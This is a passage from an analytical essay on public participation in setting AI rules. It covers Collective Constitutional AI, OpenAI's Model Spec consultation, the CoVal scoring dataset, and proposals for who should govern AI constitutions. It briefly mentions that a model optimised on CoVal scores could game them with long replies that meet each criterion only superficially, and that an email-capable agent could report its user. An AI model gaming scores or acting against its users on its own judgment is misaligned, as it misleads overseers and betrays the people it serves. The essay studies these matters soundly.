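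Some objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but that the point of polling is to ask real people. This fits the procedural view of democracy described earlier, but someone who cares only about reaching the right outcome could accept a perfect prediction. People who stay away from a discussion may also miss a chance to change their minds. That loss was small in the Google DeepMind study, where participants' own budgets moved by 15.4 points on average after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation.

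Satisfaction with a policy does not show that an agent represented someone accurately. Participants in that study generally agreed that their agent had represented them well, but this judgement explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between representation and direct discussion. A policy can also please people who had no part in it. In the earlier trial discussions, the invented people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own agents had helped to write, but also in 69% of the policies written by other groups, perhaps because most policies contained the same popular rules, such as requiring human approval for some actions.

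For a more direct test, organisers could ask people to vote on a random sample of the questions their agents had already answered, without showing them the agents' votes. The organisers could then compare how often people agree with their agents with how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, as Park and colleagues did, and check whether agreement with the agents is lower for minority groups.

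## What happened when public input was used to change models or their rules

Most of the projects described so far stopped at a result such as a ranking, a set of popular statements or an agreed budget. In three others, developers used the public's answers to train a model, revise its rules or score its replies. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a chatbot in 2023 on principles from about 1,000 Americans. In 2025, OpenAI compared about 1,000 people's preferences with its Model Spec and amended the document. It then used criteria from the same people to score its models.

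### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles written collectively by the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not also match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

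Participants used a version of Polis that let them add statements only after voting on 30. They knew the result would become rules for training an AI chatbot. Using their votes to train the model required several decisions.

| Step | Who decided | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Opening examples | Researchers | Wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own principles |
| Statements and votes | Participants | Contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes |
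| Moderation | Researchers | Removed or reworded statements, leaving 275 |
| Selection | Researchers, using participants' votes | Kept statements with a consensus score of at least 0.723 |
| Merging | Researchers | Combined statements that made the same point |
| Wording | Researchers | Turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful" |

The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they ruled out "The AI should report illegal activity" because training could not give the chatbot a way to report anything. That made sense in 2023, but it also removed a question of values. An AI agent with access to email could report its user, so organisers today would have good reason to let people vote on whether it should.

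Polis found two opinion groups, so the cut-off consensus score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The researchers chose this cut-off to make the public's constitution easier to compare with Anthropic's, not because they thought a rule needs that much support. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas.

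More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off, so the public constitution consists of rules that nearly everyone accepts and omits many questions that divide people. It also gives every principle the same weight, even if participants cared much more about some than others, and leaves the model to settle conflicts between principles.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, whereas Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

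### What one pair of models can show

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the settings.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
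| Harmlessness, from people's choices | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use the same kind of scale as Chatbot Arena, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant. They also label the same scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, which leaves some doubt about which model did better. The other three differences are negligible.

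The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the given facts don't answer the question. For example, the model might be told about a grandfather and his grandson and asked which of them was struggling with a phone. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

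If the models were equally biased and the results on the nine dimensions were independent, the public model would have a 1 in 512 chance of showing less bias on all nine. But the results are not independent, because a model that answers "there is not enough information" more often would probably improve on every dimension at once. The public model does seem to have been more reticent. It declined to answer opinion survey questions more often, so its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. A lower match can still be consistent with public input, since people can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

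With only one model per constitution, we cannot tell how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ by chance. Using the same random seeds does not solve this, because different principles lead to different training judgements, which make the two models develop differently. Training several models on each constitution would show how large the chance differences are.

Even if the difference were reliable, consulting the public might not have caused it. The public constitution was also more positive in tone, avoided repetition and mentioned disabilities explicitly, all of which Anthropic's staff could have done themselves. A stronger test would compare constitutions from several samples of the public with constitutions from several teams of staff. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the model's performance as a sign that AI alignment can become more democratic. The experiment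 supports this to the extent that a developer can train on public principles without an obvious loss of ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the public writes better rules.

Huang and colleagues read both constitutions and wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus and the other model refused to answer. Such examples show that the models could differ in the expected direction, but not how often they did. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and participants did not judge the finished model.

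### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 exercise started from its existing rules, the Model Spec. Participants ranked four replies to each request without reading the Spec. A model wrote three of the replies to represent different views of the ideal answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges as a source of selection bias.

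OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies by how well they followed the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Participants and the ranker disagreed more often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

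The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The ranker might therefore have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the ranker without the Spec. If agreement fell only from 80% to 75%, the Spec would account for little of the agreement.

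OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the gaps, in two ways:

- **Automated:** a model studied the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
- **Led by a researcher:** a person read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

The researcher noticed that participants valued attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read everything from a much larger group of participants. Another weakness of the automated method is that an edit can succeed because of how the ranker happens to process it. OpenAI warns that results could change with a different underlying model.

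OpenAI staff made the final decisions in an internal review. They distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say. They rejected proposals only for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's higher-authority rules, which users and businesses cannot override. The public was therefore more likely to influence defaults than the firmest limits.

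OpenAI's main argument for this caution is that participants judged single replies. They might approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Someone could also like a persuasive political message in one conversation but oppose a rule that lets a campaign send personalised versions to millions of voters. This is a good reason not to copy the rankings directly into the rules, but a weaker reason for staff to decide the matter themselves, because OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and asked them about the final proposals, but did not.

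### CoVal: scoring replies by the public's criteria

A ranking shows which reply someone prefers, but not why, so Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used participants' ratings of criteria from the same exercise. For each request, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. The researchers removed unusable material with the help of language models, leaving 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

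The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version usually has four criteria per request, which language models and human reviewers selected because they were popular and compatible. For the Senegal request, these are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. They leave out the Islamic context, which illustrates the researchers' warning that the core version often reflects the group's dominant views.

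In the full version, each criterion that a reply meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it counts 6 × 2 = 12. Participants did not see one another's written criteria, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, and a rating of 9 counts 9 × 1 = 9. One person's idea can therefore count three-quarters as much as one that 16 people supported. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. In the core version, the score is the share of criteria that the reply meets.

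To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 685 from the original exercise and 297 new, to rank replies to 140 of the requests. Each person ranked three replies: the earlier favourite, a version that a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The result was similar for new participants, so the criteria did not just capture the tastes of the people who wrote them.

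Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but how good 60% is also depends on how much people agree, because a scoring system puts each pair of replies in one order and can't match everyone when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer reply A, even a perfect system matches only 70% of them, and two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 95% prefer A, a perfect system matches 95%, two people agree about 90% of the time, and 60% would be a bad result.

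Hitzig and colleagues chart the agreement between raters beside their result, but do not state the figure in the text. Their other results allow a rough estimate. They averaged everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking per request, and the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd. Suppose that a share p of people agree with the crowd on each pair. The scores then match individuals

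0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p)

of the time. For this to equal 60%, p must be 70%. A perfect system would then match about 70% of individual choices, and CoVal would predict a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. The estimate assumes that the scores do equally well on close and lopsided pairs. If they do better on lopsided ones, the ceiling is even lower.

Agreement may be lower than 75% in ordinary use, because one of the three replies was written to meet the criteria. On the four original replies, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs in the full version and 58% in the core version, even though those replies had a wider range of scores. Hitzig and colleagues say the two tests are not directly comparable.

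CoVal's main advantage is that people can inspect the reasons for a score. In one request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The selection process was supposed to remove conflicts, but many religious parents would say these two requirements contradict each other. A critic can identify the disputed criterion, remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. With an ordinary preference dataset, even finding the source of the disagreement would be hard.

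OpenAI used CoVal to compare five versions of GPT-5. All scored above 50%, and the lowest-scoring was an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a diagnostic tool. They warn that a model trained to maximise them could learn to write long replies that meet each criterion only superficially.

### Public input in the rules now in force

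OpenAI's current Model Spec draws partly on public input. When OpenAI released an earlier version into the public domain, it said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications". The 2025 exercise led to further changes. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that many revisions since the first version had come from public feedback, including online forms, published criticism and organised consultations. It also revises the Spec in response to internal testing, safety policy and new products. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so wording that came from participants may have moved or changed.

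Anthropic's constitution has no comparable link to the public. When Anthropic published the results of the public experiment in 2023, it said that Claude relied on a constitution curated by employees. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a much longer text, which explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks employees, 17 named outsiders and several Claude models, which commented on drafts and wrote some first-draft text. The acknowledgements do not mention a public consultation.

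Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the new constitution doesn't mention the 2023 experiment, and argues that it incorporates none of the experiment's lessons. The second claim is harder to establish. Three of the experiment's researchers, Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin, are among the employees thanked for feedback. The constitution's guidance that Claude be even-handed on political topics also resembles the public's emphasis on impartiality. The experiment could have had some influence, though Anthropic may have reached this position for other reasons, and nobody outside the company can trace any influence.

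Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These people may know far more about ethics than a random sample would, but Anthropic chose whom to approach, and they do not represent the general public.

### Who should have the final say

Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's instructions conflict over safety. Abiri argues that, under this document, the company also chooses Claude's values more broadly: "Anthropic decides." Publishing the rules makes them transparent without making Anthropic accountable to the people the rules affect. Abiri adds that a very thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Anthropic also decides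 where the document applies. It told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

Abiri also describes the 50% overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's as 50% divergence. The figure shows that the public raised different topics, but it doesn't measure how often the public disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic could leave out accessibility, for example, without opposing it. Two teams of employees, or two samples of the public, might also produce lists with only half their ideas in common.

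The developers give several reasons for keeping control. OpenAI emphasises risks that participants cannot see in individual replies. Anthropic argues that people must be able to correct Claude because training is still unreliable and could unintentionally give it flawed values. This is a strong argument for letting a company stop or retrain a faulty model, but it does not show that the company should also choose how Claude handles abortion or elections. A public body could set those defaults while Anthropic kept the power to correct mistakes.

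Another reason is coherence. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says that writing one document forces a company to consider a model's whole character and notice tensions between its commitments. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking personally. The public constitution of 2023 lacked this kind of review because participants voted on each statement separately. Carlsmith also thinks that publication lets the public react, hold companies to account and choose between AIs with different constitutions. But this choice protects only the user, since a job applicant, for example, cannot choose which AI an employer uses to read applications.

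Rules for AI may also need to change quickly. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but criticises Anthropic for not saying who is in charge of amendments. A company could name the people who approve changes and publish their reasons without giving up control.

OpenAI lets users and businesses override many defaults, which makes its choice of defaults matter less. It says it does not want to judge morality on everyone's behalf. But it also describes defaults as powerful, and people who never change their settings get whatever the company chose.

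Several proposals would give the public more than an advisory role. *Living constitutions* (2026) distinguishes asking for input from granting binding authority, and places input without authority largely at the level of "tokenism" on Arnstein's ladder, a scale of citizen participation. Such input can still reveal where a model's behaviour conflicts with its stated values, but the paper argues that resolving disputes over values requires a deliberative body with delegated power. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar view, that the democratic legitimacy of AI constitutions depends on deliberation by a representative public.

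*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes using a public process to adopt rules, publish them with reasons, and regularly renew or amend them. The law would require this only where the stakes are high enough. Auditors could then compare a model's instructions and safeguards with the published rules.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more detailed plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after three months of training on AI. It would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the candidates for missing elements and undue risks. AI companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that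 require it, but could otherwise use any constitution.

Choosing complete documents avoids the problem of assembling rules from separate votes, and choosing three leaves room for disagreement. However, the first council could choose only from texts that others had written, although later councils could amend them. Companies have the most experience and money for writing candidates, so all three winners might come from them. The government centre would also have influence, because it would probably help prepare the training material as well as assess the candidates.

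A council of 100 can hold a serious discussion but is too small to include every minority. If members were drawn at random, there would be a 13% chance that a group making up 2% of the population had nobody on the council (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The council's choice could also depend on who happened to be selected. Before making contracts depend on the result, the government could convene two separate councils, give them the same training and candidate constitutions, and see whether they make the same choices.
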